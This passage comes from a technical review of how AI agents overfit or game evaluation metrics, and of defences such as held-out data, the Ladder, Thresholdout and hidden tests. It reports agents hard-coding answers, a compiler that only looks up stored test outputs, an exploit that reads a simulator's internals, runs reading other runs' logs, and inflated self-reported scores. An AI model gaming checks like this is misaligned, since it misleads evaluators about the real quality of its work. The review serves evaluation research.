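Once a model is trained to reduce a metric, that metric is no longer an independent check. If a model trained on solved examples makes predictions that also balance, that is some evidence that it has learned how the grid behaves. The evidence is weaker for a model trained to balance, because its predictions will balance partly as a result of that training. A small imbalance also does not guarantee an accurate answer. For example, the equation 0.01 × x = 1 has the solution x = 100, but the guess x = 90 leaves an imbalance of only 0.1 despite being off by 10. PFDelta therefore needs a second measure,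 such as the error in the predicted voltages compared with exact solutions.

The score also needs to include a measure of speed. The point of using machine learning here is to get answers faster than a conventional solver can. On the small grids in the original task, such a solver finds the exact solution, and the scoring script ignores running time. The researchers point out that a program that just called the solver would therefore get a near-perfect score. In one run, Opus had extra written guidance on how to do research and did part of what a solver does. It made the imbalance its main training target, then adjusted each prediction to shrink the imbalance that remained. This raised the gain to 91.0%, but the score does not measure how much the adjustment slowed the program.

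For the three-day runs, the researchers moved to a grid with 2,000 nodes and penalised programs that exceeded a time limit. Opus cut the loss by 88%. Codex cut it by 99.5% by using the model's prediction as the starting point for a few steps of a conventional solver, a sensible engineering solution. When the programs processed many cases at once, Codex's took about 54 milliseconds per case and Opus's took 3.3. When they processed one case at a time, Codex's took 85 milliseconds and Opus's took 68. Whether Codex's program counts as slow depends on how one measures time, so the scoring rules should specify the method before the search starts.

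### An open and a closed metric on the same task

The study of the Quran app comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same two agents worked on the same problem, first with an open metric (no held-out data, and a script that printed the answers) and then with a closed one. The table gives averages over three runs per agent, except for the counts of hard-coded verse numbers.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
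|---|---|---|
| Open metric: error on search data | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Open metric: hard-coded verse numbers per program | 0 | 19–41 |
| Closed metric: error on search data | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Closed metric: hard-coded verse numbers per program | 0 | 0 |
| Closed metric: full error on held-out data | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Closed metric: held-out error in finding and splitting verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |

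Under the open metric, all six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, refused to write special cases for single recordings and described the remaining errors as unwinnable. Codex was already ahead at that point, with errors of 0.026 to 0.044, compared with 0.062 to 0.088 for Claude Code. Codex went on for up to 30 experiments, and much of its final lead came from patches for individual recordings.

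A control submission would have shown that something was wrong. When Askarbekuly and colleagues submitted the correct answers, the error was 0.008 rather than zero because the labels of two recordings were inconsistent. Two of the Codex programs had lower errors, 0.006 and 0.005. A program that scores better than the correct answers must be fitting something else, here probably the faulty labels.

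The researchers wrote down three predictions before closing the metric. They correctly predicted that Codex would lose more than Claude Code between search data and held-out data (0.231 against 0.052), and that both agents would stay far ahead of an empty program. They were only half right in predicting that the gap between the agents would narrow or reverse on held-out data. It did narrow, but Codex's method for finding and splitting verses, which they had expected to transfer badly, worked better than Claude Code's. Codex did worse on the full error only because of its one mistake on a non-recitation. Both agents therefore wrote programs that generalised, but the open metric was not a reliable guide to which program would generalise better.

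The researchers made four changes at once, but in the paper's conclusion they credit only one of them, a paragraph telling the agents about the held-out data, with ending the memorisation. Two of the other changes seem at least as important. The script stopped printing the correct verses, which left the agents much less to memorise, and memorised answers were no help on new recordings.

The best program had an error of 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the app's hand-built software, which it has since replaced. This gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because half a point of the older software's error comes from one mistake on a recording that wasn't a recitation, and because the researchers used the held-out scores to choose the winner.

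### Leaks between runs and from simulators

Keeping the agents away from the scoring program took more than one attempt. One Codex run worked in a folder that shared its version history with other runs, and used that history to read the first study's logs and a Claude run's unfinished program. Twice, Claude runs saved notes for "future runs" in the coding tool's long-term memory. The instructions had not forbidden reading the shared history or saving notes. Another Claude run started in a folder where the test file was visible.

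The researchers threw out the contaminated runs and repeated them. From then on, each run got a fresh copy of the project, with no history, no other solutions and no test data. The notes had done no harm, because the tool stored them by folder and no later run used the same folder. But a tool's memory can carry information between runs that are supposed to be independent, so anyone setting up a search should check it as well as the project files.

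A simulator can also leak answers. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared three methods of evolving programs. One task was to finish a computing job before a deadline as cheaply as possible. At each step, the program can rent cheap machines that may disappear at any moment, rent expensive reliable ones, or wait. The score is the negative of the cost in dollars, so higher is better. During development, one method found a way to read the simulator's internal state and learn when the cheap machines would be available. This raised its score to −85.4, while the best legitimate program reached −87.6.

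The exploit made the job only 2.5% cheaper. The search had started at a score of −96.5, so a further gain of 2.2 could easily have been mistaken for ordinary progress. Held-out data would not have revealed the exploit, because the simulator would have leaked future information in new cases too, and a clean rerun would have reproduced the score. Only inspecting the code or running the program on real machines could have exposed it.

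In more than 20 preliminary runs, the other two methods did not find the exploit, so a few clean trial runs are weak evidence that a task is secure. Borthwick and colleagues redesigned the task so that programs could no longer reach the simulator's internals. It would also help to include an ideal control submission, which the organiser can create by using the machines' known availability to calculate the cheapest possible schedule. No program that follows the rules can beat that cost, and one that comes very close to it is worth inspecting.

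In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) train one model to write instructions and tools for a second model, which does the searching. From the start, the tools can reach the task only through an interface that blocks access to the scoring code, the correct answers and the internet. Each tool must also pass automatic checks and a trial in an isolated environment, and the system drops any tool that still fails after two repairs. The researchers caution that these controls are "not an independently verified guarantee".

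They also label two of their 14 tasks "quarantined". Their system matches or beats the best reported result on nine of the 14 tasks, or on seven of 12 if the quarantined tasks are excluded. On one of the quarantined tasks, a larger model raised the score from 0.74 to 0.97, while the best result they list for any other system is 0.80. A jump that large is a reason to inspect the program, even when the controls have worked as intended.

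### Loopholes in numerical checks

In mathematical search, a computer can often check a proposed construction directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, evolves programs that produce such constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Terence Tao and three co-authors, reports that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took a few hours at most. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts 67 problems in that study and notes that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

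All of this depends on the checker, which people have to write. Two ordinary features of numerical code can let an invalid construction through. One is a tolerance for rounding errors. Suppose a program has to place 26 circles in a square without overlaps, and its score is the sum of the radii. Because computers round numbers, the checker may accept overlaps up to a tiny amount ε. A program can then take a valid arrangement and increase every radius by ε/2. Touching circles now overlap by ε, which the checker accepts, and the score rises by

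26 × ε/2 = 13ε

With ε = 0.000001, the gain is 0.000013, which matters because the leading results for this problem are extremely close. Ma and colleagues list 2.635983 for several systems and 2.635999 for another, a difference of 0.000016. Such a small difference means little unless both results passed a check with the same tolerance.

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. Two circles with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and radii r₁ and r₂ do not overlap if

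(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

This check uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the program submits its numbers as fractions, a computer can evaluate both sides without rounding. The program may have to shrink its circles very slightly to pass, but its score then comes from an arrangement that is geometrically possible.

Another safeguard is to limit what the evolved code submits. In an example in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the code proposes only the centres of the circles, and the scoring program computes the radius itself, so the code cannot overstate it. The scoring program also rejects malformed output and sometimes subtracts a small penalty for numerical instability.

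The other weak point is sampling. A checker that must find the largest value of a function between 0 and 1 may test it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function sin(100πx) is zero at every one of those points but reaches 1 between them. If the goal is a low maximum, the checker wrongly gives this function a perfect score.

A cautious checker assumes the worst about the gaps. If the function's slope never exceeds L and the test points are a distance h apart, the true maximum is at most

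largest tested value + L × h/2

For this function, L is 100π, or about 314, so the checker reports 0 + 314 × 0.005 = 1.57 instead of 0. With points ten times closer together, it finds the peaks and reports 1 + 314 × 0.0005 = 1.16, near the true value of 1. The checker may score a program worse than its true value, but never better, as long as the slope limit L is proven.

Exact and cautious checks make sure that a construction satisfies the conditions in the code, but they can't show that those conditions are the right ones. *Evolving Local Corrections* leaves the choice of conditions to the mathematician, who must design a score that reflects the intended mathematics. Someone still has to prove that the construction works in general, because a good score covers only a finite set of test cases.

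## Estimating and limiting overfitting from repeated scoring

A score can be too high even when the metric is sound and the agent cannot tamper with the scoring program, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring programs favours those that scored well partly by luck. The size of the dataset and the number of programs to be scored are enough to estimate this inflation before running anything.

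### The gain from picking the best score

Suppose an agent writes N programs of exactly the same quality, and each score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let M be the largest of the N noise terms. Its mean, E[M], is the average amount by which the best score exceeds the true quality. We can derive an upper bound on E[M] with a short argument.

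For any positive number t, exp(t × M) is one of the N values of exp(t × noise), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each of those values averages exp(t²s²/2), a standard property of the normal distribution. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, exp(t × E[M]) is at most the average of exp(t × M). Together these give

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ N × exp(t²s²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t s²/2

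The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/s, and the limit is then

E[M] ≤ s × √(2 ln N)

Take programs that answer 80% of questions correctly, scored on 1,000 items. Here s = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126. With 1,000 programs, the limit is 0.0126 × 3.72 = 0.047. The real average is a little lower. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses a closer approximation from finance, in which the average gain is s × K(N) and

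K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and γ is about 0.577. K(1,000) is 3.26, so the gain is 0.041. The winner should score about 0.84 and fall back to 0.80 on fresh items. The table gives the expected gain in percentage points for other cases.

| Programs scored | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
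| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of programs. Going from 100 to 10,000 programs adds only 1.7 points when they are scored on 1,000 items, whereas using ten times as many items cuts the gain by about two thirds.

Programs from one search also tend to fail on the same items. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, nine tenths of the noise variance is shared. Shared noise moves all the scores together, so it cannot help one program beat another. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of s × √0.1, or 0.0040, so the best of 1,000 programs on 1,000 items gains only 1.3 points from it.

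The assumption of equal quality is also pessimistic. If the programs' true accuracies vary as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 0.0126, the winner should score 5.8 points above the average program. About half of that lead comes from higher true accuracy, and luck contributes 2.9 points instead of 4.1.

The bakery's program scored 0.90 on a clean rerun and 0.86 on fresh days. With 500 search days and a true quality of 0.86, the standard error s is 0.0155, and the best of 100 equally good, independent programs would be expected to score 0.039 above its true quality by chance. Selection alone could explain the whole 0.04 overfitting figure.

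### How feedback can make it worse

All of this assumes that the scores are used only to pick a winner. An agent also uses them to decide what to write next, and can combine information from many of them. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how large an effect this can have by attacking a competition leaderboard without using any knowledge of the subject.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 1,000 yes/no items and the attacker submits 500 answer sheets filled in at random. The sheets get about 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 16. The attacker keeps the sheets that score above half, about 250 of them, which average 512.6 items right. A kept sheet therefore has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any scored item.

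The attacker now takes a majority vote of the kept sheets on each item. On average, about 128 of the 250 votes on an item are right, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The majority is wrong only if that number falls below 125, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the average. The vote is therefore right on about 65% of the scored items. On new items the sheets are still random, so the vote is right half the time.

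Submitting the best single sheet would have given about 55%. The gap widens with the number of submissions k, because on n items the vote's gain grows roughly with √(k/n), while the gain from picking the best sheet grows with √((ln k)/n). With 2,000 sheets, the vote reaches about 79% and the best single sheet is still near 55%.

Blum and Hardt's experiment used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attack works even when scores are rounded as coarsely as 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 labels, and Kaggle rounded only to five decimal places.

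An agent could do something similar without meaning to, because blending the models that did well on validation data is common practice. Codex's blend of forest-carbon models, which did so badly on the test set, may be an example. However, real models contain some information, so blending them usually also improves the predictions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to release less information. It relies on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, that a researcher only cares whether a model improved on the previous best. The mechanism works as follows, restated for scores where higher is better:

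1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.02.
2. Score each new program privately.
3. If it beats the best released score by more than η, release its score, rounded to a multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, repeat the best released score and say nothing about the new program.

If the best released score is 0.80, a program that scores 0.815 is shown 0.80, and one that scores 0.823 is shown 0.82. The majority-vote attack now fails because the attacker cannot tell which random sheets scored slightly above half.

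The proof works by counting the possible replies. With a step of 0.02, the released score can rise at most about 50 times between 0 and 1, no matter how many programs the agent submits, and every other reply repeats the previous score. This limits the number of different reply histories the agent could see, and so the number of programs it could write in response. With enough data, the scores of all those programs are simultaneously close to their true values.

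After k submissions scored on n items, the released score is, with high probability, within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true quality of the best program so far. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k/n).

The guarantee is too loose for most practical datasets. With 1,000 items and 500 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of about 0.35 at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. Reducing this to 0.035 takes a million items. The mechanism did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to target it, the error in the released score was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random answer sheets.

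Blum and Hardt also offer a version that needs no fixed step. It compares the new program with the previous best item by item and releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose a new program corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes on 1,000 items and makes 20 new ones. The improvement is 0.010 and its standard error is √50/1,000, or 0.007, so the mechanism releases the new score. With 27 corrections and 23 new mistakes, the improvement is only 0.004, which is below the standard error, so the mechanism keeps the old score. Blum and Hardt describe their use of this test as heuristic, because the programs may depend on earlier scores and the mechanism repeats the test many times without correcting for the repetition.

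Other researchers have found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a "step-forward" attack on regression problems, which learns from the best score that the Ladder releases. In the paper's experiments, a variant called LadderBoot resisted the attack better. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly with m/ε³, where m is the number of accounts, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, and having ten accounts instead of one takes about ten times as much. Parallel agents that share findings but each have a private Ladder are equivalent to one competitor with several accounts, so they should share a single Ladder.

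*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a randomised version that reduces the guaranteed error from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For 1,000 items, that is a change from 0.10 to 0.06, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only on the best program so far, but an agent may want to know whether a particular program has overfitted. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues studied the general problem of answering many questions about a dataset when each question may depend on the earlier answers. *Climbing a shaky ladder* explains that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can stay even roughly accurate on more than about n² such questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving every program a score.

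*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The agent can use the training data freely, while the mechanism keeps a second dataset in reserve. For each program, Thresholdout compares the scores on the two datasets. If they differ by less than a threshold T, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the score on the reserved data with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget B. It also adds noise to the comparison, and stops returning scores once the budget is used up. The name "holdout" is slightly misleading here, because data becomes search data once any of its scores reach the agent.

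Suppose T is 0.03. If a program scores 0.86 on the training data and 0.85 on the reserved data, the agent usually receives the answer 0.86, which reveals almost nothing about the reserved data. If a program scores 0.93 and 0.84, the agent receives an answer near 0.84 and uses up one unit. The agent can therefore check any number of programs that generalise well, but only a limited number that don't.

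The protection comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probability of an answer. For n reserved items and noise of scale σ, that probability can change by at most a factor of exp(2B/(σn)). With B = 100, σ = 0.02 and 100,000 items, the factor is exp(0.1), or about 1.11, which is strong protection. With only 1,000 items, the factor rises to exp(10), or about 22,000, so the limit gives practically no protection.

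*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives confidence bounds for the mechanism. One of them has a margin of error of at least T/√β, where β is the accepted chance of failure. With T = 0.03 and β = 0.05, the margin is at least 0.13, however large the dataset. As with the Ladder, real errors may be much smaller than the proven bound.

The Ladder suits most agent searches better than Thresholdout, because a search mainly needs to detect a new best program. Thresholdout is more useful when the agent needs feedback on many programs and the dataset is very large.

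### Why human competitors overfitted little

Competitions between people have rarely gone as badly as the theoretical worst case. Blum and Hardt examined Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items and the final ranking used another 8,400. The leading 50 submissions did slightly better on the final data than on the public data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Randomly splitting the final data changed the scores by more than this difference, so it was probably due to chance. Replacing the ordinary leaderboard with the Ladder barely changed the rankings.

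A ranking can be imprecise even without overfitting. Blum and Hardt compared the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the other top ten submissions, using the final data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

Two larger studies from 2019 reached similar conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in many Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting in most of them. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy on their new ImageNet test set to differences between the old and new images, and little of it to years of reusing the old test set.

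Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation. If researchers use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model scores well above their previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder algorithm themselves.

It is less certain that agents behave like this. The Photo Quality teams made about nine submissions each, and an agent can make hundreds. The simple loop in the Quran study kept a change whenever the score improved, which is like a Ladder with a step of zero, except that the agent could also read the scores of rejected changes. AIRA2 makes even more use of the scores, because it ranks every program in its population by score. However, programs from one search are similar to each other, which reduces the risk of overfitting. The human evidence is therefore a reasonable guide for a short search on a large dataset, but a poor one for thousands of scorings on a small dataset or for an agent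 that can see which items it got wrong.

### What MLE-bench shows about agents

Most of the direct evidence on agents comes from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 Kaggle competitions that OpenAI turned into tasks for agents. An agent earns a medal if its final program would have won one on the original leaderboard. The agent normally chooses that program by validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that when Toledo and colleagues (2025) chose by test score instead, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on another research agent, notes that the gap between validation and test scores can also misdirect the search itself.

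The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better method of choosing could recover, and no method that follows the rules could recover all of it. They don't measure the damage done by overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours lucky programs. With 1,000 equally good programs and 1,000 test items, the choice would appear to gain four points even if the agent had not overfitted at all.

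Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the gap to agents reporting inflated scores for their own work and to the use of the same validation data for both the search and the final choice. They add that faulty code and changing data splits can distort the scores. In one example, an agent had to predict which of two chatbots a user would prefer, or whether the user would call it a tie. The metric was log loss, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. The agent stored the correct answers as names but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function did not report an error and returned 0.0 for any predictions.

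AIRA2 proposes a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It fixes the data split once for all programs, scores them in a separate container where the agent cannot see the correct answers, and uses different data for the search and for the final choice. This procedure kept the agents improving between 24 and 72 hours, when they had otherwise stalled.

Without the procedure, performance was roughly flat. The average percentile fell by half a point, far less than its standard error of about four points, and the share of runs that earned a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. With the procedure, the medal share rose from 57.8% to 61.1%. The gap in average percentile between runs with and without the procedure is clearer, at 15 points after 24 hours and nearly 20 after 72.

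To look for true overfitting, the researchers chose the final program in two ways, using either the 10% of data that had guided the search or the separate 10%. The difference was marginal, and test results improved over time with both. Choosing the program with the best test score would have added only about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. They therefore attributed the earlier decline to noisy evaluation.

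That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. Using separate data for the final choice was tested on its own and made little difference. The fixed split and the outside scoring were not tested separately, so the gain could come from less noise, from agents no longer reporting their own scores, or from both. A further experiment could distinguish these by letting agents report their own scores on a fixed split, or by having an outside program score them on changing splits.

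Rising test results also do not rule out overfitting. A program's true quality can improve from 0.80 to 0.86 while its search score rises from 0.81 to 0.90, which widens the generalisation gap from 0.01 to 0.04. Plotting this gap against the number of programs scored would test for overfitting more directly. The searches were also fairly small. On tasks with slow training, an ordinary agent can evaluate only about 1 to 20 programs a day, so eight workers at that rate would evaluate at most 480 in three days.

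Medal rates have since risen, and newer systems have adopted similar protections. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose scoring runs as a separate service outside its working environment. With a 24-hour limit, the agent won medals in 70.7% of the 75 competitions, and with a 48-hour limit it won medals in 76.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of four medals could be due to chance. The paper's comparison excludes systems that had used feedback from the test set, as the official leaderboard does.

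Pro² Agent also has a rule similar to the Ladder's step. In its research phase, it sets a target for each change before trying it, and reverses the change if the improvement falls short. But it bases the target on the gain it expects, not on the noise in the score. Chen and colleagues report that the agent reached medal standard within five such experiments on difficult tasks, while a competing system, MARS, typically evaluated more than 70 versions. If all the versions were equally good, luck would raise the best of 70 scores about twice as much as the best of five. Pro² Agent follows its experiments with a tuning phase that scores further versions, so luck can raise its final score more than the five experiments suggest.

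### Choosing data sizes and the number of scorings

Adding search data is usually the most effective protection. Halving the luck in the best score among 1,000 equally good programs requires either four times as much data or scoring only 12 programs. Limiting the number of scorings matters more if the agent combines feedback, as in the majority-vote attack. The gain from overfitting then depends on √(k/n), where k is the number of scorings and n is the amount of data, so a quarter of the scorings has the same effect as four times the data.

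Whoever runs the search should record every scored program, including those the agent abandoned, because the estimate of overfitting depends on how many were scored. A full record is also needed when people choose among finished methods, as with ERA's 87 single-cell programs, or compare an agent with simpler sampling that had a different number of attempts.

Scoring the finalists on a separate dataset removes the luck they accumulated during the search, but choosing among them adds some back. Suppose the bakery sets aside 100 of its 230 held-out days to choose among five finalists of equal quality. With so few days, s is 0.035, and the winner's score on them will be about 0.04 too high on average. The bakery would then have to report the score on the remaining 130 days, with a margin of error of ±0.06 instead of ±0.045. AIRA2 set aside a tenth of its labelled data for the final choice and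 gained little from doing so. With only a few hundred items, it may be better to choose by the search score and save all the held-out data for the final report.

The estimate of luck can also serve as a threshold. The shop manager's habit scores 0.85. If the agent wrote 100 programs that were no better than this habit, the best would score about 0.89 on the 500 search days, just below the bakery's 0.90. With 1,000 such programs, the threshold would be 0.90 and the bakery's result would be unremarkable. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the programs as independent and ignores the noise in the manager's score. It does not replace a test on fresh days.

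### Moving the threshold inside the search

Gençay, an independent researcher, applied this kind of threshold while the search was still running. In his study, a language model proposed trading strategies for stocks or funds and tested each on historical prices. The score was the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Finance researchers already correct the winner's Sharpe ratio for the number of strategies tried, but usually after the search has ended.

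Gençay's threshold, which he calls the bar, is

bar = √V × K(N)

where N is the number of strategies scored so far and V is the variance of their scores. It estimates the best score that luck alone would produce. With V = 0.12 and N = 100, the bar is 0.35 × 2.53, or about 0.88. The search accepts a strategy only if it beats both the previous best and the bar. The system checks the winner again at the end, because the bar may have risen in the meantime. If the winner fails, the system reports that it found nothing it can certify.

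Of the 37 searches with the bar, most of which had about 100 candidates, 36 reported no strategy. All 16 searches without the bar reported one. Gençay then tested each selected strategy on later data, and every 95% confidence interval included zero, even for the one certified strategy, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 (−0.29 to 1.54). The bar stopped the system from presenting weak strategies as discoveries, but it did not help the model find better ones.

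It also saved money in three runs, where Gençay stopped the search once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the full budget, and their results on later data were not clearly different from those of full-length searches.

An agent can also exploit a threshold that depends on its own trials. Adding a strategy with an average score increases N, which raises the threshold slightly, but reduces V, which lowers the threshold more. Suppose an agent has scored 30 strategies and adds 30 more that all score exactly the average. K(N) rises by 13% and √V falls by 30%, so the threshold drops by 21%, and a strategy that failed earlier could now pass.

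Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average duplicates into 12 recorded searches, and the bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for V before the search reduced the median fall to 0.05, and using a bar that can never go down eliminated it. When the bar could fall, the model produced slightly more near-duplicates if it was shown the bar (69% of candidates) than if it wasn't (65%). There was no such increase when the bar couldn't fall. With three runs per condition, this is only a hint that a model might learn to lower the bar by submitting near-duplicates.

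The strategies were also so similar that, by one measure, about 100 of them were equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent ones. This makes a threshold based on the full count too strict. Gençay kept the full count anyway, because an agent could lower the effective count (the equivalent number of independent strategies) by submitting near-copies. He recommends calculating the effective count once, after the search, and reporting it alongside the result.

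The study cannot show how often the bar rejects a strategy that works, because none of the searches contained a strategy known to be good. The confidence intervals also extended about 0.9 on either side, so a moderate real advantage could have gone unnoticed. Before relying on such a bar, the organiser could test it on simulated data by adding control submissions with a known, modest advantage and counting how many the search accepts.

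## Hidden tests for generated code

For most software, the executable quality measure is a test suite, a set of small programs that each run the code on one input and check the result. The score is the share of tests that pass. A specification usually covers far more inputs than anyone can try, so a test suite only samples the required behaviour.

Passing every test would be good evidence that the code rarely fails if the tests were a random sample the agent had never seen. Code that fails on 5% of inputs has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, of passing 59 random tests. This calculation no longer applies when an agent can run the tests and revise its code until all 59 pass. The code may contain special cases for the tested inputs, or its features may work separately but not together. The agent may also have edited the tests. Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, serve the same purpose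 as held-out data.

### A function that passes five tests

Suppose the bakery wants a function that divides a day's loaves among its branches in proportion to their forecasts. Each branch must get a whole number of loaves, and the numbers must add up to the total. The agent's function multiplies the total by each branch's share of the forecasts and rounds to the nearest whole number.

| Test | Loaves | Forecasts | Required answer | Function's answer |
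|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (visible) | 100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 2 (visible) | 90 | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 (visible) | 10 | 30, 70 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| 4 (visible) | 0 | 20, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 5 (visible) | 12 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 (hidden) | 100 | 20, 20, 20 | Adds up to 100 | 33, 33, 33 |

The function passes the five visible tests but fails the hidden sixth test because it loses a loaf. The sixth test checks an *invariant*, a property that every correct answer must have. Checking it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the bakery can run the test on thousands of random inputs.

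The agent could still pass all six tests with a function that gives all leftover loaves to the last branch. With 100 loaves and 30 equal branches, 29 would get 3 loaves each and the last would get 13. To catch this, the bakery needs another invariant, for example that each branch's number is within one loaf of its exact share.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (110,000 lines). An agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite.

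Each visible test exercises one feature, and each hidden test usually combines several. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. A task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests on average. A reference program passes both suites, which shows that the tests are satisfiable, and the researchers say that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. They define the gap as

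gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The study covered about 2,000 runs and three search methods. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Strong and weak models alike scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The table shows four of the programs that the paper describes in detail.

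| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separately written features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

To make the first program, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program looked up each test program in this table and printed the stored output without compiling anything. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, but the search loop selected the table because it had a higher visible score.

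Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but could not share information. In the database program, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the last program in the table under human supervision, using a large public suite of C programs as tests, and nobody had tuned it to SpecBench. It compiled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, such as one that called a function with too many arguments. The public suite contained only valid programs. SpecBench's hidden suite for this task has 299 tests, of which 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code. The paper describes the 46 visible tests as covering ordinary language features. An agent could therefore lose up to 20 points on behaviour that no visible test covered.

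Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

However, these tasks differed in more than length. Most of the short ones were in Python, and all the long ones were in C or Go. Short and long tasks also had around 50 visible tests each, so a visible test had to cover about 100 lines of reference code in the short tasks and more than 800 in the long ones.

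Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that such tests help an agent that could already write the combined features but had no reason to, and may not help when the combinations are too hard for it.

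The gap widened with longer searches in an earlier study, which the paper includes as an appendix. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the hidden score grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Some of this gap may be harmless, because doubling the speed of a program that accounts for 1% of training time saves only 0.5%, which is easy to miss among ordinary variations in running time.

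### Do stronger models game less?

Zhao and colleagues report that stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. They measured strength by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and called this measure a "coarse proxy".

The trend is weaker evidence about gaming than it seems. If two models both pass 98% of the visible tests, and one passes 60% of the hidden tests while the other passes 80%, their gaps are 38 and 18 points. When visible scores are almost equal, a smaller gap just means a higher hidden score. The finding therefore means that models with better exam results wrote better programs, which is plausible but doesn't show that they were less likely to exploit the tests.

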